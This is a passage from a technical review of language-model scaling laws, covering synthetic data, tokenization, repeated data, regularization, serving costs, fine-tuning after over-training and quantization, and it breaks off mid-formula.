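The study also suggests that a dataset's quality depends on the compute budget. The best filter kept the top 3% of the text at 10²⁰ operations and, by extrapolation, the top 30% at 10²³. *InfoLaw* (2026) likewise recommends favoring quality at small budgets and diversity at large ones, and *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that leaving the data unfiltered can work best for language models. A single Q for each dataset cannot represent this dependence on compute, since the same document may help a large run and hurt a small one.

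### Rephrased and synthetic text

Developers can also use one model to write training text for another. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of doing so, training over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Mistral-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, rewrote web pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. It also wrote new textbook chapters on topics taken from web pages. The baseline was unfiltered text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

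A mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone 5 to 10 times faster at the larger data budgets. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on the web pages, and training only on textbooks was clearly worse. A finer search over mixtures found that the best share of Wikipedia-style text was consistently about 30%. The best share of questions and answers fell from about 50% in small runs toward 30% in larger ones, while the best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale.

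The speed-up excludes the compute needed to write the synthetic text. By the 2N rule, the generator uses about 14 billion operations per token it writes, while training a one-billion-parameter model takes 6 billion per token. If a third of the text is synthetic, writing it adds nearly 80% to the compute for that training run, before counting the compute used to read the source pages. This addition matters much less if the model being trained is larger or if several models share the text. The baseline was also weak. Part of the gain might have come from ordinary filtering, which Kang's team did not include as a comparison.

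Larger models did not reliably generate better training text. Text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was better than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model gave no further improvement and did worse on Wikipedia-style rewriting. *BeyondWeb* (2025) also found that the quality of the rephrasing model did not predict the quality of its text.

Some theorists had predicted "model collapse", a decline in quality when models train on text that other models wrote, even if that text is a small share of the data. Kang and colleagues saw no such decline with rephrased text, though their results with textbook-style text partly fit the prediction. They trained only one generation of models, so they did not test what happens when each generation trains on text from the one before.

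The effect on the split is less clear. Fitting the three-term formula to each mixture gave the lowest E for one third Wikipedia-style text and the highest for web text alone, but a change in E doesn't move the optimum. The paper doesn't list the exponents for each mixture, so readers cannot calculate the best ratios. In the separate fits, a mixture with two thirds rephrased text did slightly better than one with a third as data grew, but slightly worse as models grew, a hint that the mixture may affect the split. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that, in models of 14 to 600 million parameters, the value of a paraphrased token relative to a new one depended on the model's size, the tokens-per-parameter ratio and the amount of paraphrased text already in use. So q is not constant either, and the calculation with a fixed q is only a first approximation.

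*BeyondWeb* reports more favourable results for larger models. Its rephrased data beat Nemotron-Synth, another synthetic dataset, by 3.1, 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Because both datasets are synthetic, this comparison provides little evidence on whether synthetic text keeps its advantage over web text as models grow.

### Tokens or bytes

A token is an arbitrary unit of text. A tokenizer with longer tokens splits the same book into fewer of them, so 20 tokens per parameter is a different amount of text under different tokenizers. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, tested whether the ratio should count data in bytes instead, the units in which computers store text (one per letter in plain English).

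They trained 988 models that read bytes and group them internally, with average group sizes set between 1 and 12 bytes, and 320 models with ordinary tokenizers. Compute budgets ranged from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10²¹ operations. For English, the best ratio of training data to model size stayed near 60 bytes per parameter regardless of token length. In tokens, that is about 59 per parameter for a character-level tokenizer, 13 for the Llama 3 tokenizer, which averages 4.57 bytes per token, and 10 for a tokenizer that allows tokens of several words.

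The reason is that longer tokens reduce the compute needed to process text. Compute is about 6N·(bytes/T), where N is the number of parameters and T is the number of bytes per token. Doubling T halves the compute needed for a given text, and the fitted law splits the saving about equally between a model 1.43 times larger and 1.39 times as much text. The number of tokens then falls by 30%, so the best number of tokens per parameter roughly halves. It would have stayed the same if tokens were the natural unit.

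Bytes are a better unit for English but don't work across languages. Russian letters take two bytes each and Hindi letters three, so the same sentence takes more bytes than in English. The team trained separate models for six languages at 10²⁰ operations, and for a version of English padded with a meaningless byte between each pair of bytes.

| Language | Bytes for the same sentences (English = 1) | Best bytes per parameter | Loss in bits per byte | Loss adjusted for length |
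| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1.0 | 62 | 0.960 | 0.96 |
| French | 1.2 | 58 | 0.795 | 0.95 |
| Vietnamese | 1.4 | 61 | 0.602 | 0.84 |
| Arabic | 1.6 | 76 | 0.564 | 0.90 |
| Russian | 2.0 | 96 | 0.461 | 0.92 |
| Padded English | 2.0 | 91 | 0.492 | 0.98 |
| Hindi | 2.6 | 96 | 0.337 | 0.88 |

The last column multiplies the loss by the relative length of the text. Languages that need more bytes tend to favour more bytes per parameter, but the relation is loose. Padded English holds the same information as English in twice as many bytes, so the ratio would have doubled to 124 if it depended only on information, but it rose to 91. Keeping bytes per parameter constant when changing tokenizer is therefore sound advice for English, but at best a rough guide for other languages.

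Limisiewicz and colleagues used one learning rate for every run. Porian's team had found that tuning the optimizer changed the exponent for model size by about 0.1, so the trend with compute is less reliable than the finding about bytes, which compares models at the same budget.

### Comparing losses across datasets

Loss per token depends on how long the tokens are. Suppose a model with the Llama 3 tokenizer has a loss of 3.0 nats per token, and its tokens average 4.57 bytes. Its loss is then 0.66 nats per byte, or 0.95 bits per byte. A character-level model that predicted the same text equally well would report a loss of 0.66 nats per token. Researchers can use bits per byte to compare tokenizers on the same text because it doesn't depend on token length.

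This measure does not make different texts comparable. Russian looks twice as predictable as English by this measure, but so does the same English text with filler added. Most of the gap disappears in the adjusted column.

Texts differ in predictability even within one language and tokenizer. When Subramanyam and colleagues tested their models on text from outside the training dataset, the fitted E rose from 3.44 to 4.54 while β hardly changed. The models were the same, so the difference came entirely from the test text. A model trained and tested on cleaner text may therefore have a lower loss simply because that text is easier to predict.

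The remedy is to score every model on one shared test set, as Kang and colleagues did with Wikipedia articles and 14 kinds of text from the Pile. The choice of test still matters, because a model will do badly if its training data leaves out words common in the test. Studies of the best compute split partly avoid the problem by finding the lowest loss among models trained on the same data and scored on the same test, and only then comparing the resulting exponents across datasets.

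### A ratio for molecules

Chemists train similar models on molecules written as strings of symbols. In *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained 300 such models, with 1 million to 650 million parameters, on datasets of 100 million to 3 billion tokens. They used five notations for the molecules and fitted the three-term formula separately for each notation.

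| Notation | α | β | Implied exponent for N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSMILES | 0.059 | 0.362 | 0.86 |
| SAFE | 0.020 | 0.200 | 0.91 |
| FragLink | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.95 |
| SMILES | 0.017 | 0.430 | 0.96 |
| FragSeq | 0.019 | 0.521 | 0.96 |

These exponents are far above Chinchilla's 0.5 and even above Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73. A tenfold increase in compute would lower the best tokens-per-parameter ratio by a factor of five to nine, depending on the notation.

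The exact values are not very reliable. With α at 0.017, doubling the model removes only about 1% of the size term, so over this range the term is almost flat and hard to distinguish from E. A small error in one can produce a large error in the other. Xu and colleagues also compared losses between the five notations, reasoning that they share a vocabulary. A shared vocabulary isn't enough to make the losses comparable, because a notation that spreads a molecule over more tokens can have a lower loss per token without predicting the molecule any better. Comparing the total loss per molecule would avoid this problem.

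The direction of the result is more believable than its size, though other fields have also found different directions. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) studied models of jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. The optimal split between model size and data was balanced for models trained from scratch, but pretraining on a mixture of jet types shifted it strongly toward more data.

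## Experiments with repeated data

### The supply of text

Under equal scaling, the optimal amount of training text grows as the square root of compute. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the compute used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a developer who follows equal scaling needs about twice as much text every year, but Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put the growth of web text at only about 3% a year. The largest run in Our World in Data's chart, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model with that budget would have 2.8 trillion parameters and 56 trillion training tokens.

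The usual estimate of how much text exists comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), they put the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected training sets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032. The stock would be enough for a compute-optimal run of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which they expected in 2028. If training compute grew 4.3-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra, runs would reach that scale in mid-2029. Over-training by a factor of five would exhaust the stock by 2027.

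The 300 trillion figure includes repeated tokens. In 2022 the same group had predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It revised the forecast partly because carefully filtered web pages were found to match curated sources, and partly because models can train on the same text more than once without much harm. Counting repeats raised the estimate by a factor of two to five, so without them it would be roughly 60 to 150 trillion tokens. How soon text runs out therefore depends on how useful repeated tokens are for training.

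### How repeated tokens lose value

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of repeating training data in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens and for up to 1,500 epochs. They repeated each model's whole corpus, shuffling it every epoch. Because models can memorise text they see many times, the team measured loss on held-out text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion different tokens. Repeating data for up to about four epochs also made no significant difference to average scores on 19 language tasks.

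To turn this into a law, they assumed that each extra epoch is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, about 94% in their fit. If U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of epochs, then D = RU, and the effective number of tokens is

D_eff = U + 15.4·U·(1 − e^(−(R−1)/15.4))

D_eff replaces D in Chinchilla's formula. For small R the expression is close to RU, so early repeats count almost in full. For large R it levels off at 16.4U, and no amount of further repetition helps. For a corpus of 100 billion tokens, it gives:

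| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Average worth of a repeated token | Worth of a token in the last epoch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.52 trillion | 0.36 | 0.08 |

The small exponent on data further reduces the effect of repetition. With the team's value of 0.353, the data term is only 2.5% larger after four epochs than it would be with the same number of fresh tokens, 16% larger after 16 epochs, and 41% larger after 40.

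### More epochs or more parameters

Muennighoff and colleagues discounted parameters in the same way, reasoning that a huge model can't learn much more from a small corpus than a modest one can. The discount applies to parameters beyond the optimal number for a single pass over U, which is about one per 20 tokens. Its constant is 5.3, compared with 15.4 for repeated data, so excess parameters lose value faster. In the comparison of 8.7-billion-parameter models, the full formula predicts a penalty of about 0.7%, nearly three quarters of it from the discount on parameters.

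Since extra parameters lose value faster than extra epochs, the best split shifts toward epochs as compute grows. For a corpus of 100 billion tokens, one optimal pass takes a 5.1-billion-parameter model. Minimising the formula numerically at larger budgets gives:

| Compute, relative to one optimal pass | Equal scaling | 2023 law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 16 billion parameters, 3.2 epochs | 14 billion parameters, 3.7 epochs |
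| 100 times | 51 billion parameters, 10 epochs | 37 billion parameters, 14 epochs |
| 1,000 times | 161 billion parameters, 32 epochs | 101 billion parameters, 50 epochs |

Muennighoff and colleagues tested their scaling law for repeated data with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ operations. The model sized by their law had 27% fewer parameters than the one sized by Chinchilla's, trained for about 10 epochs instead of 7, and reached a lower loss. They also applied the law to Galactica, a model for scientific text with 120 billion parameters, which was trained on 106 billion tokens for 4.25 epochs. The law predicts that training a model with 40 billion parameters for nearly 13 epochs would have been a better use of the same compute.

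A known flaw of the formula is that it cannot predict harm from repetition, only that repetition stops helping. In the experiments, too many epochs or parameters made the loss rise, and the team left most such runs out of the fit. They suspected that better regularization, meaning techniques that discourage a model from memorising its training text, would prevent this rise.

### Stronger regularization

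Kim and colleagues showed that they were largely right. They fixed the corpus at 200 million tokens of web text and put no limit on compute. Their main tool was weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each update, so that only patterns the data keep reinforcing survive. Most developers set it to 0.1. At that setting, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million parameters, even after the team tuned the number of epochs for each. The best values turned out to be 0.8 for a model of 150 million parameters and 3.2 for the two largest. With weight decay, learning rate and epochs all tuned, the loss fell smoothly with model size:

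L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02 (N in billions)

The best loss with the standard recipe was 3.75. That recipe would need an estimated 2.29 times as much text to reach 3.43, the limit for an infinitely large model. The factor was already 2.09 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, so the estimate depends little on extrapolating to infinite size.

They then trained several models on the same corpus with different random seeds and averaged their predictions. Such an ensemble beat a single large model, and just three 300-million-parameter models together had a loss below the 3.43 limit. The projected loss for an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models was 3.17, equivalent to having 5.17 times as much text. The largest ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much. Running an ensemble takes more compute because every member must process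 every token, so they distilled an ensemble of eight models into a single 300-million-parameter model by training it on a mixture of the original corpus and text the eight had jointly generated. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of its size.

These results change what the 2023 constants mean. Researchers infer the value of a repeated token from the loss a model reaches, so a training recipe that encourages memorisation makes both repeated text and extra parameters look less valuable than they are. The 2023 formula predicts that, on 200 million tokens, growing a model from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters lowers the loss by only about 0.02. The drop is 0.3 on Kim and colleagues' fitted curve, and their larger models did best with fewer epochs, 8 instead of 16. The advice to put extra compute into epochs ahead of parameters may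 therefore result from weak regularisation.

Earlier studies reported that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked tokens, benefit more from repeated text than ordinary language models do. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced this result in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* using models of 257 million parameters and a weight decay of 0.1. The diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60, compared with 3.88 for the ordinary model. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 for the diffusion model and 3.42 for the ordinary model, so the diffusion model no longer had an advantage.

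### The June 2026 law

Xu and colleagues also proposed a law for well-regularized models. They trained five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million unique tokens, tuning epochs, learning rate and weight decay for each combination. Going from 100 to 400 million tokens helped the larger models more, which Chinchilla's additive formula can't represent. Their formula, called SoftQ, allows for this:

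L = E + [A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α))]^(α/ρ)

The constant ρ sets how sharply the scarcer resource becomes the limit on performance. The formula has the same general form as the one Videau and colleagues proposed for single-pass training, but with fewer free exponents.

SoftQ revises the 2023 law by linking model size and data through a single joint term, instead of discounting excess parameters, and by leaving out the number of epochs. It describes the best loss a developer can get from N parameters and U unique tokens with unlimited compute, so it can't be used to divide a limited budget between parameters and epochs. When the team fitted it to the three smaller corpora and predicted the results for 400 million tokens, the typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for Chinchilla's formula and 0.033 for the 2023 law. SoftQ also fitted the runs of Kim and colleagues best.

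The exponents come from the theory that models learn discrete skills in order of frequency. That theory's rule for data fits the Chinchilla runs badly. The theory's success in these experiments supports that rule only weakly, because the corpora differ in size by just a factor of four.

### The July 2026 law and its three regimes

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* keeps the exponential decay of 2023 but replaces the constant 15.4 with a quantity M that varies from run to run. M is the most that endless repetition can add, as a multiple of the corpus:

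M = K·(U/N)^(−0.42)·N^(−0.41), with ln K = 10.93

The fit used models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and corpora of 30 million to 30 billion tokens. With 20 unique tokens per parameter, these constants give an M of about 19 for the smallest model and 4 for the largest. Extrapolating to 3 billion parameters gives an M of about 2. The paper therefore recommends four epochs only for models around that size, and fewer for larger ones.

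When the formula is multiplied out, the two powers of N almost cancel, leaving M proportional to U^(−0.42)·N^0.01. For a fixed corpus, the ceiling therefore hardly depends on model size, which the paper's summary obscures. The ceiling falls with model size in the paper's comparisons because the larger models also had more text. The exponents have wide error bars (−0.71 to −0.15 for the first), so the near-cancellation could be a coincidence.

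The law divides training into three regimes:

- A run is compute-bound when further passes over the same text would still lower the loss. The room for improvement lies between the loss after one epoch and the loss with U·(1 + M) effective tokens.
- It is data-bound once repetition has delivered nearly all of that. Only new text helps.
- It is model-bound when the loss is close to E + A/N^α, the floor for a model of that size. New text no longer helps, and the developer needs a larger model.

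The compute-bound regime shrinks as M decreases, and a developer with a large model and a large corpus needs new text after little more than one epoch.

The evidence for this is weaker than the experiment's 250,000-plus GPU-hours suggest. A version of the law fitted to the two smallest sizes predicted the losses of the others with a typical error of about 8%. By comparison, the 2023 experiments found a 0.5% difference in loss between four epochs and fresh text. The paper also acknowledges that any error in the single-pass formula affects its estimate of what a repeated token is worth.

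### Measuring the worth of a repeat directly

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided the last problem. For each of five model sizes, from 23 to 361 million parameters, they trained single-pass models on increasing amounts of fresh text. They could then look up how much fresh text gives the same loss as a repeated run. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. On average, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after

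R ≈ 2.7·(D/N)^0.24

epochs, which is about 5 or 6 at 20 training tokens per parameter and 10 or 11 at 300. Repeats were therefore worth more when the model had more tokens per parameter, whereas the July law implies the opposite. When Chai and Xiong inferred the worth from a fitted formula instead, as the July study had, the trend became inconsistent. Their direct measurements are the better evidence on this point, at least for small models.

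They also measured what repetition costs relative to the same number of fresh tokens. The extra loss, in bits per byte, was about

0.0203·z^1.07, where z = (R − 1)·N/U

and N includes embeddings. The cost rises with extra epochs and falls with unique text per parameter. Four epochs at 20 training tokens per parameter give a z of about 0.6 and a cost of about 0.01, in line with the 2023 finding. This version can also represent harm. About a quarter of the repeated runs with a suitable comparison ended worse than a single pass over the same text, which no formula based on effective tokens can reproduce unless repeated tokens have negative worth. Adding a cost in z to Chinchilla's formula cut the typical fitting error from 13% to 3%.

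The variable z helps explain why some reports find that larger models tolerate less repetition and others find that they don't. On a fixed corpus of a billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from 15.3 for a model with 127 million parameters to 3.6 for one with 2 billion. When the corpus grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near four from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The fitted July law implies the reverse in both cases. Weight decay may account for some of this disagreement, since Chai and Xiong used none, the July study tuned it, and strong weight decay helps most when a model is large relative to its corpus.

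| Law | What determines the worth of repeats | Can repetition raise the loss? | Model sizes tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Epochs | No | 10 million to 9 billion |
| June 2026 | Not modelled, since epochs are tuned | No | 72 million to 1.4 billion |
| July 2026 | Epochs, model size, unique tokens per parameter | No | 14 to 600 million |
| September 2026 | Extra epochs, unique tokens per parameter | Yes | 23 million to 361 million, with separate tests up to 2 billion |

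### Filtering hard and repeating, or filtering less

A strict filter leaves better text but less of it, so a developer has to repeat it sooner. Suppose a pool holds 10 trillion tokens and a filter keeps the best tenth, each token of which is worth two average ones. Applying the 2023 decay to both options gives:

| Training tokens | Filtered: epochs | Filtered: effective tokens | Unfiltered: epochs | Unfiltered: effective tokens |
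| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 2 trillion | 0.1 | 1 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 10 | 15.6 trillion | 1 | 10 trillion |
| 40 trillion | 40 | 30 trillion | 4 | 37 trillion |

The two options break even at about 29 trillion training tokens, when the model is on its 29th epoch of the filtered text. The best filter therefore depends on the compute budget, as Goyal and colleagues argued in 2024, and should be looser for larger budgets. The experiments on matching data to benchmarks showed the same pattern.

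Muennighoff and colleagues compared training on filtered, repeated text with training on unfiltered text, though at only one compute budget. They trained 4.2-billion-parameter models on 84 billion tokens, starting from a pool about twice that size. In one experiment, they kept the quarter of the text that a model trained on Wikipedia found most predictable and went through it nearly twice. This beat unfiltered text on the language tasks. In another, they removed every document that shared a 100-character passage with another document and trained on the remaining 21 billion tokens for four epochs, which did not help. Filtering helped more on a noisier collection of web pages. As an alternative, they added Python code, which could make up half of the training tokens without hurting scores on language tasks. None of these runs went much beyond four epochs, so they don't show how strict filtering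 can be before it stops helping.

The simple calculation also assumes that all text loses value equally fast when repeated. When Chai and Xiong trained small models on seven kinds of text, repetition did more harm with the more predictable kinds. By the 16th epoch, the loss on GitHub code had risen 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while the loss on books had not risen. Filtering for predictable text could therefore mean that the loss starts rising after fewer epochs. The order of repeats also affected the loss, which was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher when models read each portion of the corpus several times in a row instead of returning to it once per epoch.

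### Extrapolating to frontier scale

The laws give very different results when extended to large models. For a trillion-parameter model trained for four passes over 5 trillion unique tokens, a repeated token is worth 0.91 of a fresh one under the 2023 law, about 0.11 under the July law, and more than one half under Chai and Xiong's formula. The July figure relies on extrapolating more than 1,600-fold in model size from exponents with wide error bars, and the 2023 figure relies on the assumption that scale makes no difference. A developer choosing between repeating a corpus and paying for new text would reach opposite conclusions from these two laws.

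The lowest attainable loss is just as uncertain. For infinitely large models, SoftQ gives a loss of 0.306 + 2.249/U^0.125, with U in billions of tokens. At 15 trillion tokens that is about 1.0, well below the irreducible loss in other fits. Kim and colleagues used web text from the same collection, with corpora of up to 1.6 billion tokens, and estimated a limit of 1.89 to 1.96 for unlimited data. Both curves fit their own small runs well. Kim and colleagues also project that their gains in data efficiency will persist at larger scales, based on four corpus sizes, the largest eight times the smallest.

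In practice, developers mix data sources and repeat some more than others. When Chai and Xiong repeated only part of the data, their formula for repeating the whole corpus overstated the harm from repetition by a factor of about four.

Even if strong regularization works equally well at scale, using it fully may take too much compute. Kim and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter model had seven parameters for every unique token and trained for eight epochs. With the same ratio and number of epochs, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would require 105 trillion parameters and about 7.6 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly 80 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

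## Serving costs and the ratios developers choose

Chinchilla's rule gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute and ignores what the model costs to run afterward. That suits a research model with few users, but a popular model can soon use more compute in service than it used in training. By the 6ND and 2N rules, serving D_s tokens takes as much compute as training when

2N·D_s = 6ND, or D_s = 3D

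Serving a model has used as much compute as training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, regardless of its size. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its break-even point is 4.2 trillion, counting prompts as well as answers. A service handling 10 billion tokens a day would get there in 14 months. Training on more tokens adds compute once, but adding parameters increases the compute for every token served, so heavy use favors a smaller model trained for longer.

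Two families of open models show the trade-off between training and serving compute. Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023), in *Cerebras-GPT*, trained seven models of 111 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model took 6.3 × 10²¹ operations to train and reached a loss of 1.704 on the Pile. A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained on 300 billion tokens, took 6.1 × 10²¹ operations and reached 1.720. The Pythia model's loss is about 1% higher, but it needs well under half as much compute to serve each token. Dey and colleagues estimated that, counting both training and expected serving compute, most of their models kept an advantage over Pythia until each had served about 200 billion tokens.

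### Minimising training and serving together

Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the compute budget and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, fixed the loss and looked for the lowest lifetime compute, 6ND + 2N·D_s. Their solution differs from Chinchilla's by a single factor. Suppose a developer makes the model 1% smaller and adds enough training text to keep the loss the same. Lifetime compute falls by 1% because every operation count is proportional to N, but the extra text raises the training part. The two effects cancel when

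αA/N^α = (βB/D^β)·(1 + D_s/3D)

If the model is never served, the last factor is 1 and the equation reduces to Chinchilla's condition. At the break-even point, the factor is 2. The equation has no general algebraic solution, so Sardana and colleagues solved it numerically.

"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" considers a 30-billion-parameter model, which Chinchilla's published formula would train on 1.56 trillion tokens. If the model will serve 10 trillion tokens, training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text reaches the same loss with the least total compute. Training compute rises from 2.8 to 3.6 × 10²³ operations, but serving compute falls from 6.0 to 2.7 × 10²³, so the total falls by 28%.

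The starting model has 52 tokens per parameter instead of 20 because the published formula contains the fitting error that Besiroglu and colleagues later found. With their refitted constants, the same method gives these results for a model as good as a compute-optimal one of 30 billion parameters:

| Tokens served | Best N | Best D | Tokens per parameter | Lifetime compute saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
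| None | 30 billion | 0.58 trillion | 19 | 0% |
| 1 trillion | 20 billion | 0.92 trillion | 46 | 8% |
| 10 trillion | 12 billion | 2.5 trillion | 210 | 43% |
| 100 trillion | 7.6 billion | 9.5 trillion | 1,250 | 68% |

More training data can make up for a smaller model only up to a point. In the refitted formula, unlimited text removes only the data term, so no model smaller than 4.4 billion parameters, about 15% of the compute-optimal size, could match the 30-billion-parameter one. An earlier analysis by Harm de Vries put this critical size at about 30%. Sardana and colleagues found no evidence for a critical size because the loss of their small models never stopped falling, but a loss can keep falling indefinitely and still stay above a larger model's.

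Minimising cost instead of operations strengthens the case for small models. Because memory speed limits generation, Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips use only 1% of their arithmetic capacity when generating text, compared with 50% in training. If a model must match the quality of a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and serve 10 trillion tokens, minimising operations gives 41.6 billion parameters and 7.9 trillion training tokens. Minimising cost gives 21.5 billion parameters and 27 trillion training tokens, and cuts the bill from $51.5 million to $23.8 million. However, the 1% figure is for small batches, so a busy service that processes many requests together has less to gain.

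The method also assumes that the developer can forecast demand before training and that demand doesn't depend on the model's size, although a smaller, faster model may attract more use. The cost of serving also depends on the model's internal design. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) holds model size and training data fixed, for example at 7 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens, and looks for the design that runs most efficiently. These analyses consider one answer per question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that over-training can also be worthwhile when a model makes many attempts at each question.

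### Predicting the loss of over-trained models

Most of the runs behind Chinchilla's formula had fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter, so the last two rows of the table are extrapolations. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested whether such extrapolations work. They wrote the formula in terms of compute and the ratio M = D/N. If α and β are equal, it becomes

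L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η))·C^(−η), with η = α/2

At any fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the loss above E then falls with compute at the same rate. On a logarithmic plot, over-training raises the line without changing its slope. The team trained 104 models with ratios from 5 to 640 and saw roughly parallel lines. They fitted the formula to five small runs, four at 20 tokens per parameter and one at 320. The formula predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 per parameter, to within 0.7%. That model's training run used 300 times as much compute as the five small runs combined.

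Benchmark results were harder to predict. The 1.4-billion-parameter model's average error rate on 17 tasks was within 3.6% of the forecast, but forecasts for single tasks could be very inaccurate. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on C4, the forecast for HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, was off by 80%.

Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, using up to 10,000 tokens per parameter at the smallest size (150 million parameters) and up to 1,000 at larger sizes. Loss and benchmark scores kept improving across the whole range. But when they fitted Chinchilla's formula only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated how much more training data would help. Including the longer runs raised the fitted irreducible loss, E, from 0.17 to 1.45, but the formula still fit the smallest model's longest runs poorly.

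The two results are compatible. Gadre and colleagues included an over-trained model in their fit and extrapolated the ratio by a factor of two, while the restricted fit extrapolated it by a factor of up to 100. In their 2026 tests, Videau and colleagues also found Chinchilla's formula less accurate on longer runs than their more flexible one. A developer planning a heavily over-trained model should include some over-trained small runs in the fit. Without them, the formula predicts better performance from small models than they achieve, and the ratios derived from it are probably too high.

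### Fine-tuning after long training

After initial training, developers normally fine-tune a model, training it further on a small set of examples so that it follows instructions. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that long initial training can make the fine-tuned model worse. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in its initial training, and fine-tuned each on the same conversations. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterward, it scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions and about 2% lower on science questions.

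The team's explanation was that models become more sensitive to parameter changes the longer they are trained. They trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the finished parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models trained on more tokens, and eventually the extra damage outweighed the benefit of the extra text. Fine-tuning, which also changes parameters, had a similar effect. Smaller fine-tuning steps reduced the damage, but sometimes the models learned the new skill less well.

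A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such harm at 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the smaller model got worse at 2,500 or more, so the larger one may not have trained for long enough. Larger models may instead be more robust, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, blame the falling learning rate instead of the number of tokens. A high learning rate means large steps, which throw a model out of narrow valleys in the loss landscape. As the steps shrink, the model can settle into a narrower valley, where small changes to its parameters raise the loss more. In SmolLM3, an open 3-billion-parameter model trained mostly at a constant learning rate, this sensitivity stayed flat until the learning rate began to fall, then rose sharply.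 Fine-tuning then caused much more forgetting.

This timing is hard to explain by token count. The evidence is still correlational, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't fully explain why longer training did harm in the earlier controlled runs, where the learning rate fell to zero for every model. Longer runs spend more steps at low learning rates, which might reconcile the findings, but neither team tested that.

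Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models without decaying the learning rate. Their 8-billion-parameter model finished pre-training with a loss 0.127 higher than the best model trained with decay, but after fine-tuning it scored 1.1 points higher on average over three tests. The advantage was only 0.3 points for a 1-billion-parameter model. They report that the benefit persists under over-training, in a run of 2 trillion tokens. So some of the harm that over-training does to fine-tuning comes from the training schedule, which a developer can change without giving up the small model.

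### Storing parameters in fewer bits

Developers also cut serving costs by quantization, which rounds each parameter from 16 bits to as few as 3 or 4 so that the chips have less to fetch from memory. This could clash with over-training, since the same developers want both. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models of 30 to 220 million parameters on up to 26 billion tokens and rounded them afterward. The extra loss followed

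δ = c·(D^γ_D/N^γ_N)·e^(−P/γ_P)

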